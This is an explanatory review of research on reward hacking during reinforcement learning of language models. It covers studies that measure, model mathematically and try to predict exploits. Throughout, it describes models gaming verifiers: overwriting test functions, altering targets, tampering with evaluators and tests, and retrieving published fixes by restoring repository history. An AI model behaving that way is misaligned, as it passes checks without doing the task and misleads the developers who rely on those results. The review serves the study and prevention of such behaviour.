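Developers often train on easy problems first. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, hacking began earlier with this ordering than with many of the others. They suggest this is because the ordering leaves hard problems until late in the run, when correct solutions are rare and compete only weakly with an exploit the model has already found. This is a version of the scarcity argument, and it fits Wu and Tang's finding that capping honest reward made hacking begin earlier.

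But scarcity alone doesn't obviously predict the result. Easy problems early in the run should protect the model by giving it plenty of reward for honest solutions. If easy-first training is still worse overall, the later concentration of hard problems must outweigh that protection, perhaps because the exploit survives the easy phase at a low level and then spreads quickly.

The definition of onset may also exaggerate the effect, because the measured hacking rate depends on the problems in the current batch. Suppose a model hacks 20% of the time on easy problems and 60% on hard ones. Its hacking rate would be 40% on a batch with equal numbers of each, below the halfway mark that defines onset, but 60% on a batch of only hard problems. An easy-first run could therefore cross that mark earlier than a mixed run even if the model's behaviour on each problem were the same. Testing the models from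 both runs on the same fixed set of problems would separate this measurement effect from a real change in behaviour.

The result still complicates the saturation argument because, when hard problems come last, late hacking coincides with low honest success on the current batch. A late onset therefore doesn't show that a reward near its ceiling caused the hacking. The same confound would arise with NVIDIA's easy-to-hard schedule for Nemotron 3 Nano. The result is compatible with the more modest saturation claim that hacks make up a growing share of late gains.

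Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four problem orderings designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings of the same problems. The models also solved more problems honestly before hacking began, a relative gain of 4.7%. The ordinary orderings included easy-first and one that put the most hackable problems first, so the advantage over a random order may be smaller. Still, reordering a fixed set of problems greatly changed when one exploit took over, and reward level and starting frequency alone can't explain that change.

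### How much the starting frequency matters

Lyu and colleagues found that propensity was essential to prediction, while Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate didn't determine onset. These results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Lyu and colleagues used propensity together with the acceptance rate to rank exploits that competed within the same run, under the same recipe. Deng and colleagues compared whole runs, in which the recipe, the model and chance could all change the timing.

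Their measures of the starting frequency also differ. The initial hacking rate in SimHack includes unrewarded attempts to replace the tests, and even correct solutions that came with weakened tests, so it is closer to propensity than to exposure. Propensity alone was also a poor predictor in the study by Lyu and colleagues. The later threshold also gives the recipe more time to have an effect, since an exploit has to grow from a small share to half of all rollouts.

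*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a simpler experiment in which both the recipe and the acceptance rate stayed fixed. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model was asked to write stories about an ancient forest, and in each run it was secretly rewarded for using one particular word.

| Secretly rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
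|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The word always earned its reward, so *f* was 1 throughout, and ranking the words by starting frequency gave exactly the right order. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that a lower frequency slows an exploit's spread but never makes the exploit safe. That holds only for exploits the model samples at least occasionally during the run, because a rarer one might never appear.

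The researchers then secretly rewarded the word "silver" while asking the model to follow writing rules, and varied how hard it was to earn the ordinary reward for following them. "Silver" reached half of the responses after 38 steps when the ordinary reward was practically unreachable. It took 47 and 51 steps in two runs where the ordinary reward was at its maximum from the start, and 58 and 77 steps in two where the model could gradually improve. The word spread faster at both extremes of difficulty than in between, which gives some support to both the scarcity and the saturation arguments.

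However, the secret reward was added to the ordinary one, so the model could earn it without giving up on the task. It resembles a speed or brevity bonus, which gains influence when the main reward stops varying, more than an exploit that passes the same tests as honest work. The comparison also appears to rest on one run per setting, and Deng and colleagues show how much onset can vary between identical runs.

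### A few cheating examples before training

If the starting frequency matters, small changes to a model before reinforcement learning should have large effects later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model receives a problem file and a test file and must return both, so it can write a valid expression, change the target or make the test accept anything. The researchers could compute the right answer exactly, and counted a rollout as a hack if it passed the test without solving the original problem.

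They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two learned to hack. The other six improved at the game even though the same loopholes were available.

Next, the researchers took the models that hadn't hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers often do. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, were hacks. The models still almost never hacked after this fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, though, several began to exploit the test within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate of 96%.

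Khalifa and colleagues then removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with that model. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and honest accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any condition they compared. This is good evidence that the few cheating examples caused the change, rather than fine-tuning in general, though the researchers describe the comparison for only one model.

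The examples also influenced which exploit the model learned. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach and left the test untouched.

In a further experiment with three smaller models, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking started later with 5% than with the higher shares. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three shares eventually led to a hacking rate of about 80%, so the starting frequency mainly affected the timing. In the other two models, the 5% share also led to less hacking at the end.

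Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked, even after fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, and two smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time. The same examples may have raised the propensity to hack by different amounts in different models, but the researchers didn't measure the very low starting rates that would show this.

In the two models that hacked without fine-tuning, honest accuracy levelled off when hacking began, as both the saturation and scarcity arguments would predict. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it fell instead. Hacking could have caused the fall, because a model that rewrites the test doesn't need to solve the problem. The timing therefore doesn't show that stalled progress caused the hacking, and removing the cheating examples prevented the hacking without making the game any easier.

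### Models that can hack but rarely do

The research group EleutherAI wanted to study hacking but struggled to produce it. *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a verifier vulnerable to it. The prompts contained hints from which a model could work out the exploits. The researchers tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts at a solution that passed because the tests were weak.

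After fine-tuning on 371 examples of some exploits, Qwen3-32B and the similarly capable GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of the exploits in a new set when asked to look. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20B used about 25% of them and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5%, which suggests that ability wasn't the main obstacle to hacking for Qwen3-32B. EleutherAI suspects that this weak inclination to hack explains why the smaller Qwen3 models learned slowly.

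Qwen3 models aren't generally resistant to reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter version hacked readily in Deng and colleagues' experiments, and Wu and Tang found final hack rates above 75% in two Qwen3 models. In those experiments, one simple exploit, replacing the test function, worked on every problem. EleutherAI used many exploits, each of which earned reward on only some problems. That would have lowered the model's exposure to each exploit, although the setups also differed in many other ways.

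### Measuring the risk before hacking is common

Propensity is hard to measure when an exploit is very rare. If an exploit doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its true frequency could still be almost 1 in 1,300. In a later study, EleutherAI tried to estimate such small probabilities by giving the model the opening words of reasoning that might lead to an exploit. The researchers counted how often an exploit followed, then adjusted for how unlikely the model was to write that opening by itself, a method called importance sampling. To get natural openings, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, let the copy reason, and used the first few words of that reasoning.

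Early in training, the estimates were usually too low by a factor of between 100 and 100,000. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The estimates were low because they relied on openings about exploitation, while most early exploits looked accidental and didn't begin with any thought of exploiting. Of 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 62.5% had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits later on.

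The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Measured over the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that would later exceed a 10% rate from those that wouldn't (an AUROC of 1). But there were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models trained on unrelated data, which EleutherAI acknowledges made the task unrealistically easy. EleutherAI also fine-tuned models on exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, so it hasn't shown that the trend would predict which exploits reinforcement learning would select.

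Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether a model's understanding of its verifier could warn of reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that three known exploits could pass. At regular checkpoints, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and what would explain the difference. Two judge models scored the answers. They call this understanding PRIME, and their overall score for it is the share of hacked solutions for which the model did well on all three questions.

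| Sign | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Model begins to recognise which solutions are correct | 27 |
| Model begins to predict what the tests will accept | 47 |
| Model begins to explain how an exploit works | 103 |
| Overall PRIME score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| At least a quarter of rollouts are hacks at two consecutive checks | 164 |

The PRIME score predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. Checkpoints with a high score and a hacking rate below 5% reached an average rate of 37% within 20 steps, while those with a low score that were already hacking 15–30% of the time reached only 25%. However, the exact 40-step lead depends on the thresholds, and Beigi and colleagues call the value of 0.35 descriptive.

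The questions also prompt the model to look for a gap between the tests and the task, so a high score shows that it can recognise an exploit, but not that it is inclined to use one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored highest of the models compared, at 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. EleutherAI found the same distinction between ability and inclination in Qwen3.

The honest pass rate in the main run peaked at 49% around step 100, about when the model began to explain exploits, and later fell to 12%. Honest headroom was still large when hacking took over, so the takeover is hard to attribute to honest success approaching its ceiling.

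Beigi and colleagues took a model that was hacking in 40% of its rollouts and trained it with a complete set of tests that the exploits couldn't fool. After 80 steps, hacking had dropped to 3%, but the PRIME score had barely changed. When they restored the weak tests, hacking passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. What a model has already learned can therefore affect how soon hacking rises, which is another reason the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine onset.

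## How strongly training favours an exploit as honest success rises

Training experiments usually change several things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the honest success rate. In a simple mathematical model, we can vary that rate alone. The worked examples below are original illustrations rather than published results, though several papers have derived the underlying equation for reinforcement learning.

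### Two competing behaviours

Suppose that on one task a model either works honestly or attempts a single exploit, and that training changes only the exploit share *x*. The honest success rate *s* and the exploit acceptance rate *f* stay fixed. The average reward is the pass rate, *p* = (1 − *x*)*s* + *xf*. An exploit attempt earns *f* on average, so before any normalisation its expected advantage is

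*f* − *p* = (1 − *x*)(*f* − *s*)

and that of an honest attempt is *s* − *p* = −*x*(*f* − *s*). The two differ by exactly *f* − *s*.

An update rule then has to turn these advantages into new probabilities. One common idealisation chooses the probabilities with the highest expected advantage, minus a penalty for moving away from the current ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that this rule multiplies each behaviour's probability by exp(*η* × advantage), where *η* is the step size, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Rescaling doesn't affect the odds *x*/(1 − *x*), so each update multiplies the odds by exp(*η*(*f* − *s*)). If one unit of time is the number of updates over which *η* adds up to 1, then

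d/d*t* ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = *f* − *s*

The left side equals d*x*/d*t* divided by *x*(1 − *x*), which gives the growth equation:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f* − *s*)

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe natural selection. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects it to the natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that measures step size by how much the model's probabilities change.

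As *x* grows from 0.001 to 0.5, its log odds rise from −6.9 to 0, which takes 6.9/(*f* − *s*) units of time. If the exploit always works (*f* = 1), this is about 9 units when *s* is 0.2, 138 when *s* is 0.95 and 691 when *s* is 0.99. The exploit keeps growing, but at a rate proportional to the honest headroom, 1 − *s*.

An exploit that is less reliable than honest work becomes less common during training. If *f* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, the log odds of the exploit fall by 0.3 per unit of time, and its share drops from 10% to 1% in 8 units.

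Rad and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion by instead comparing how often the verifier accepts correct and incorrect responses. They predict that incorrect responses will die out whenever it accepts correct ones more often. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted. A judge that accepts every correct answer and 60% of exploit attempts satisfies their condition. But a model can't produce correct answers at will. If only 20% of its honest attempts succeed, the exploit earns three times as much reward on average and will spread.

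Naturally occurring test errors may be less dangerous than this example. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the number of wrong programs accepted fell slightly in one model family, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts. There may be no single way of exploiting such errors that training can strengthen.

### A race between the exploit and honest learning

In practice *s* usually rises during training, which slows the exploit's growth. Suppose *s* starts at 0.2 and the gap to 1 shrinks exponentially, falling by 63% every *τ* units of time. An exploit with *f* = 1 then gains a total of 0.8*τ* in log odds over the run. If it starts at 0.1% of rollouts, it ends at about 5% when *τ* is 5 and about 75% when *τ* is 10. The same exploit on the same task can therefore stay rare or become dominant, depending on how fast the model learns to do the task honestly.

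In this example, most of the exploit's growth comes early, while honest success is low, which supports the scarcity argument over the claim that hacking accelerates near the ceiling. Later honest success doesn't reverse that growth, because once *s* reaches 1, an exploit with *f* = 1 earns the same reward as honest work and its share stops changing. The example also understates the risk in one respect, since the model makes fewer honest attempts as the exploit spreads, which should slow honest learning.

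The equation probably also understates how much the exploit's starting frequency matters. Rad and colleagues show that an ordinary gradient step, without the penalty for changing probabilities, replaces *x*(1 − *x*) with its square. Growth from 0.001 to 0.5 then takes 147 times as long at every value of *s*, so the contrast between low and high *s* is unchanged. But halving the starting frequency now roughly doubles the time instead of adding a small constant.

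Prime Intellect's hidden-word experiment gives a rough test of the two versions. "Copper" took about 4 times as many steps as the more common "Forgotten" to appear in half of the stories. The replicator equation predicts 2.3 times as many steps from the words' starting frequencies, and the squared version predicts 20 times as many. A real network shares parameters among all its behaviours and matches neither idealised version exactly.

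### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group with pass rate *p*, an accepted rollout gets

(1 − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) = √((1 − *p*)/*p*)

and a rejected one gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An accepted rollout's advantage is thus 2.0 at a pass rate of 0.2, 0.23 at 0.95 and 0.10 at 0.99. Averaging over accepted and rejected attempts, the exploit's lead over honest work becomes

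(*f* − *s*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*))

While the exploit is rare, *p* nearly equals *s*, so the initial growth rate is (*f* − *s*)/√(*s*(1 − *s*)). Multiplying this rate by the exploit's propensity gives essentially the expected-advantage score of Lyu and colleagues, which helped explain why exploits took hold on hard problems but not easy ones.

For an exploit that always works, the rate simplifies to √((1 − *s*)/*s*). Near the ceiling, cutting the honest headroom by a factor of 100 now reduces the rate by a factor of only 10. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) describes dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size for each task, and reports that it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model mainly when reward variance differed between tasks. If all tasks had the same pass rate, a higher learning rate would have the same effect.

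Small groups weaken this compensation. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight produces on average 54% of the large-group update at a pass rate of 0.05 or 0.95. The same formula gives 84% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.99. When the pass rate is close to 1, a group of eight usually contains one failure or none. With one failure, each pass gets an advantage of 0.38 whatever the pass rate, so the strength of training depends on how often a failure appears. That frequency is again roughly proportional to the headroom.

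The table shows how long an exploit with *f* = 1 takes to grow from 0.001 to 0.5 if its initial growth rate stays constant. The last column assumes that training discards uniform groups.

| Honest success rate | No normalisation | Normalised, very large groups | Normalised, groups of eight | Groups of eight, uniform groups replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.95 | 138 | 30 | 56 | 19 |
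| 0.99 | 691 | 69 | 265 | 20 |
| Slowdown from 0.2 to 0.99 | 80 times | 20 times | 65 times | 6 times |

In every column, the exploit grows more slowly when honest success is high, but the size of the slowdown depends heavily on the recipe. Comparisons within a column are more meaningful than comparisons between columns, because normalisation changes the size of every update. Letting *p* change as the exploit spreads would alter the large-group times only slightly, to 3.8, 29 and 65.

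### Replacing uniform groups

Dynamic sampling, which replaces uniform groups with mixed ones, has the largest effect in the table. A group of eight is mixed 83% of the time at a pass rate of 0.2, 34% at 0.95 and 8% at 0.99. If every task in the run has the same pass rate, dynamic sampling divides the number of updates the exploit needs to grow by roughly 1.2, 3 and 13 respectively. With dynamic sampling, the exploit spreads almost as fast at 0.99 as at 0.95.

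Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, prove that keeping only mixed groups multiplies the expected advantage of an accepted rollout by 1/(1 − *p*^(*G* − 1)), where *p* is the pass rate and *G* is the group size. For groups of eight, this factor is 3.3 at a pass rate of 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. It applies to both honest passes and accepted exploits. The average rises because it no longer includes the zeros from all-pass groups, not because a pass in any particular group is worth more. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this selection effect but doesn't remove it.

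The faster growth also comes from measuring per update rather than per rollout. At a pass rate of 0.99, the system samples about 13 groups for every one it keeps, so the exploit grows no faster per rollout than it would without the filter. When tasks have different pass rates, refilling the batch increases the weight of every surviving group by the same factor. This keeps the overall update large when most tasks are nearly solved, but doesn't give those tasks more weight relative to hard ones.

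### Eighty tasks that improve and twenty that don't

The saturation argument is about a whole task set, so a second example uses 100 tasks. At first, the model solves each of 80 tasks half the time and never solves the other 20. By the end of training, it always solves the 80 but still never solves the 20. Every task has an exploit that always works, but the model rarely attempts it.

Without normalisation, training favours the exploit on a task by *f* − *s*, the extra reward it earns over honest work. The total over all tasks changes as follows.

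| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pull on the 80 tasks | 80 × 0.5 = 40 | 0 |
| Pull on the 20 tasks | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 |
| Total pull toward the exploit | 60 | 20 |
| Missing reward that honest work can still earn | 40 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Missing reward that only the exploit can earn | One third | All |

In this example, the total pull toward the exploit falls by two thirds, as the scarcity argument predicts. But the share of the remaining gains available only through the exploit rises from a third to 100%, as the modest saturation argument predicts. Normalisation makes the total fall by less. In groups of eight, a lone exploit has an expected advantage of 0.93 on a task with *s* = 0.5 and 2.65 on a task with *s* = 0, so the total drops from 127 to 53.

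As honest success rises, training also begins to disfavour unreliable exploits, if the model attempts an exploit equally often on every task. The total pull is then 100 times the difference between *f* and the average honest success rate. An exploit with *f* = 0.7 has a pull of +30 early on, when the average is 0.4, but −10 once the average reaches 0.8, because it loses more reward on the 80 solved tasks than it gains on the other 20. A model that can tell solved tasks from unsolved ones could keep using the exploit on the unsolved 20.

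### When the total matters and when the share does

The total matters most when the size of each update scales with the gradient. With a fixed learning rate and no refilling, a pull one third as strong moves the model one third as far per step. If the exploit has a single propensity across all tasks, that propensity takes about 12 units to grow from 0.001 to 0.5 at the early rate and 35 at the late rate. A run of fixed length might end before the exploit becomes common.

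The total also matters if something holds the exploit back, such as a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference copy of the model. In the two-behaviour model, growth stops when the exploit's odds have increased by a factor of exp((*f* − *s*)/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1 and the exploit starts at 0.001 with *f* = 1, its final share is 75% when *s* is 0.2 but less than 0.2% when *s* is 0.95. With such a penalty, high honest success therefore keeps the exploit rare permanently. *DAPO* and the main runs of Lyu and colleagues omit the penalty, so high honest success only delays a fully reliable exploit there.

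The share matters more when something restores the update to full size. Dynamic sampling does this, and the end of the 100-task example is an extreme case. The 80 solved tasks produce only all-pass groups, and the other 20 produce only all-fail groups unless a rollout uses the exploit, so every group the filter keeps contains an accepted exploit. With an exploit share of 0.001, filling a batch of 32 groups would require sampling about 20,000, so a practical system would probably hit a sampling limit first. Real task sets also include partly solved tasks, which would supply most of the batch. Still, a filter meant to preserve the learning signal can concentrate training on exploits.

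Optimisers can have a similar effect. AdamW, which *DAPO* uses, divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient size. If all gradients gradually shrink to a third, the updates return to roughly their former size, and their effect depends on the direction of the remaining gradient. The compensation isn't exact, because AdamW adds a small constant to the divisor and many recipes also limit the overall gradient size or shrink the parameters slightly at each step.

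Rescaling amplifies sampling noise as well as the signal. When few groups are informative, random differences between rollouts can make up most of the gradient, and the optimiser treats them as real advantages. In a saturated run, the policy may therefore change at random as well as shift toward exploits.

### Hacks and correct responses under gradient flow

The two-behaviour model treats exploits and honest work as separate options whose success rates don't change. In September 2026, Moya and colleagues published a more general analysis that makes neither assumption. They sort responses by outcome into correct, hacked (incorrect but accepted by the verifier) and rejected. They study gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that most increases expected reward.

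Let *q* be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. For each type of response there is also a direction in parameter space that most increases its log probability. Calling these directions **h** for hacks, **c** for correct responses and **r** for rejected ones, the result is

d/d*t* ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *p*(1 − *p*) × [(**h** − **c**)·(**c** − **r**) + *q*‖**h** − **c**‖²]

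The first term in the brackets, which Moya and colleagues call correctness-to-hack leakage, measures whether learning to be correct also teaches the model to hack. Suppose a judge tends to accept answers with a confident conclusion. If confident conclusions are more common in correct answers than in rejected ones, and more common still in hacks, then training toward correctness also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. Leakage is negative when features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones, such as careful calculation, are rare in hacks.

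The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the update points more toward hacks when the model already produces more of them.

Proposition 3.2 of the paper states that the hacked share grows exactly when the sum of the two terms is positive. This can create a tipping point. For example, if leakage is −0.2 and ‖**h** − **c**‖² is 1, the hacked share shrinks when hacks make up less than 20% of accepted responses and grows when they make up more. The tipping point moves during training because the directions change as the model changes.

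Proposition 3.1 gives the exact condition for reward to rise while correctness falls, which is that at some moment

*p* × (growth of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (growth of *p*)

Suppose the pass rate is 0.8 and a tenth of accepted responses are hacks. If the pass rate then rises by 0.02 and the hacked share by 0.03, the increase in hacks lowers correctness by about 0.024, while the higher pass rate raises it by 0.018, so correctness falls even though reward rises.

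In small simulated decision problems, Moya and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the initial hacked share. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout the recorded period. These results fit the idea that the initial share matters independently of any reward ceiling.

### What the factor *p*(1 − *p*) says about the ceiling

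The factor *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.16 at a pass rate of 0.2 to 0.0099 at 0.99, so if the bracketed terms stay the same, the mix of hacks and correct responses shifts 16 times more slowly near the ceiling. Combining this result with Bay and Yearick's identity shows that on a single task, GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces the factor with its square root, which reduces the slowdown to 4 times. The sign of the bracket stays the same, so being near the ceiling or dividing by the standard deviation can't by itself turn a shift toward correct responses into a shift toward hacks on one task. Across several tasks, normalisation changes how much each task counts, so it could reverse the overall direction.

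The factor is also zero when the pass rate is zero, which qualifies the scarcity argument. Each success on an unsolved task counts for a lot, but there are few to learn from. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits had to be rewarded a few hundred times before they took hold.

*p*(1 − *p*) alone can be misleading for a whole task set. If a model always passes 80% of its tasks and always fails the rest, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16, but the bracket is zero because no task has both accepted and rejected responses. Moya and colleagues average over all tasks and note that the overall trend may not hold on each task.

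Moya and colleagues also work through the simplest case, a single task with one response of each type and a separate parameter for each. The log odds of a hack against a correct response then change at the rate

(1 − *p*) × (probability of a hack − probability of a correct response)

Whichever is more common gains ground, since the verifier rewards both equally. Near the ceiling the rate approaches zero and the mix freezes. A run that saturates with a fifth of its accepted responses hacked would tend to stay that way, because the reward gives no reason to replace hacks with correct responses. (In the same paper, Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't reveal which accepted responses are hacks.)

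### How an exploit spreads from one task to another

The model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update on one task changes its behaviour on others. The update raises the odds of a hack on another task if it reinforces hacking there more than correct work. This is likely when the exploit looks the same on every task. Code that overrides the test function is nearly identical for every programming puzzle, whereas each correct solution is different, so the updates that reinforce the override add up across tasks.

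Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment may show this effect. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses, then trained it with GRPO.

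After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Correct responses and hacks were equally common in the fine-tuning data and earned equal rewards, so their starting frequency doesn't explain the outcome. Hacks may have become more common because copying works the same way on every prompt and was more reliable than applying the rules, though the experiment doesn't separate these two advantages. The researchers planted both the hint and the hacks, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

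Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show the spread between tasks more directly, though with refusals rather than exploits. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to act as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were otherwise the same.

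The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero, although it had never been penalised for answering them. Rewarding a behaviour on one set of tasks also changed what the model did on the other. Similarly, an exploit that earns reward on unsolved tasks could appear on solved ones. If it always works there too, it earns the same reward as honest work, so training does not discourage it.

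Tasks aren't always coupled this strongly. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) points out that an update direction can suit some tasks and fit others poorly, so an exploit might stay confined to similar tasks. In the 100-task example, training on the 20 unsolved tasks would then favour the exploit there just as strongly late as early, regardless of progress on the other 80.

### Assumptions that real runs break

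The equations above are more reliable for comparing conditions than for predicting when an exploit will take over, because real training differs from them in several ways.

- Success rates change. The two-behaviour model fixes *f*, but a model can refine an exploit until it works more often, as Wu and Tang's models did when they replaced made-up checks with print statements. It can also discover an exploit that it never attempted before, which the equations can't create from a share of zero.
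- Verifiers reject some correct work. Moya and colleagues assume that every correct response passes. If some fail, training may suppress them, and total correctness can fall even while hacks are declining.
- Groups are finite. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting randomness to genetic drift, the chance changes in a small population. A rare exploit may disappear before it earns a reward, or spread early because of a lucky sample.
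- The verifier and the task mix change. Developers add tests, reorder tasks and filter out solved ones. These changes alter *p*, *s* and *f* without any learning by the model.
- Developers reuse rollouts. Gradient flow uses the current model's probabilities at every moment, while practical systems often make several updates from one batch. Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, found that with 32 updates per batch instead of one, GRPO's score on a coding benchmark fell from 0.67 to 0.24.
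- Many recipes clip large changes in probability. With a limit of 20%, *DAPO* notes, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the next round of sampling. If an exploit depended on one such token and the limit held exactly, it would need about 34 rounds to grow from 0.001 to 0.5, however scarce honest success was. Raising the limit to 28%, as *DAPO* does, would cut this to about 25.

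## Why frontier developers report hacking late in training

A reliable exploit should spread slowly when reward is close to its ceiling, because honest attempts earn almost as much. Yet the Qwen team has written that new exploits appeared in the later stages of training, and Anthropic has written that it found one model's hacking only late in the run. Anthropic was describing when it noticed the hacking, which may have started earlier.

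Late hacking has four plausible explanations, which make different predictions about the pass rate at the time it takes off.

| Explanation | What happens | Pass rate when hacking takes off | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Honest gains run out, and exploits supply the rest | Close to the most that honest work can reach | Adding solvable tasks delays hacking |
| Growing capability | The model becomes able to find or carry out an exploit | Any level | A more capable starting model hacks sooner |
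| Slow multiplication | A rare exploit needs many updates to become common | Any level | The exploit's share climbs steadily from early on |
| Late detection | Hacking starts early and nobody notices | Any level, and lower than at the reported date if reward was still rising | Rechecking stored rollouts moves the start date back |

Of the four explanations, only saturation links the start of hacking to a particular reward level. A middling pass rate when hacking starts would be evidence against saturation but wouldn't help choose among the other three. More than one explanation may also apply to the same run.

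### New exploits in a Qwen training run

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, published in February 2026, describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to repair real software projects. A project's stored history can contain the published fix, so the Qwen team removed later changes and the link to the online copy. Later in training, however, "many new ways of reward hacking" emerged. The model tried to restore the link or to download the project's history by other means. The team had left network access open for legitimate work such as installing packages.

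The team dates these exploits by stage of training rather than pass rate. It had filtered out overly easy tasks beforehand, so the run would have started with headroom. The finished Qwen model solved 70.6% to 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified, depending on the software that connected it to the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 78% to 79% in the same comparison, so the Qwen model hadn't reached the benchmark's ceiling.

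That score is only a rough guide to the reward when hacking began. The benchmark's tasks differ from the training tasks, and the team made the finished model by distilling several specialised models, including the software-engineering model, into one.

The report's main evidence on timing is a pair of plots of SWE-bench Verified score against training steps for two runs, only one of which had a rule blocking the new exploits. According to the caption, the model learned to retrieve the answers "as model capability increases".

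The plots can't establish that link because they show scores, not how often the model hacked. Without the blocking rule, a retrieved fix counts as a solved task, so a rising curve could reflect better programming, more retrieval or both. Capability and the number of updates also increase together within a run, so an exploit that needed many updates to spread would produce the same pattern as one that needed a more capable model.

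In the run with the blocking rule, rollouts also grew longer during training, from an average of 50 turns to 130, where a turn is one command and its result. This suggests how capability could matter. Longer rollouts offer more chances to try an exploit, so more of them would include an attempt even if the model were no more inclined to make one at each turn. At a constant rate of 1 attempt per 10,000 turns, for example, 0.5% of 50-turn rollouts would include an attempt, compared with 1.3% of 130-turn rollouts.

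### Which behaviours earned reward

In June 2026, the Qwen team published more detailed measurements in *The Verification Horizon*. Its review of coding rollouts covered suspicious behaviours beyond test tampering and solution retrieval.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's stored history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
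| Writing code with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two ways of obtaining an existing fix were associated with above-average success. The other behaviours were often more common but less successful, so the most frequent suspicious behaviour isn't necessarily the one that training will strengthen. The associations were also weak, with a correlation of only 0.054 between retrieving a solution and passing.

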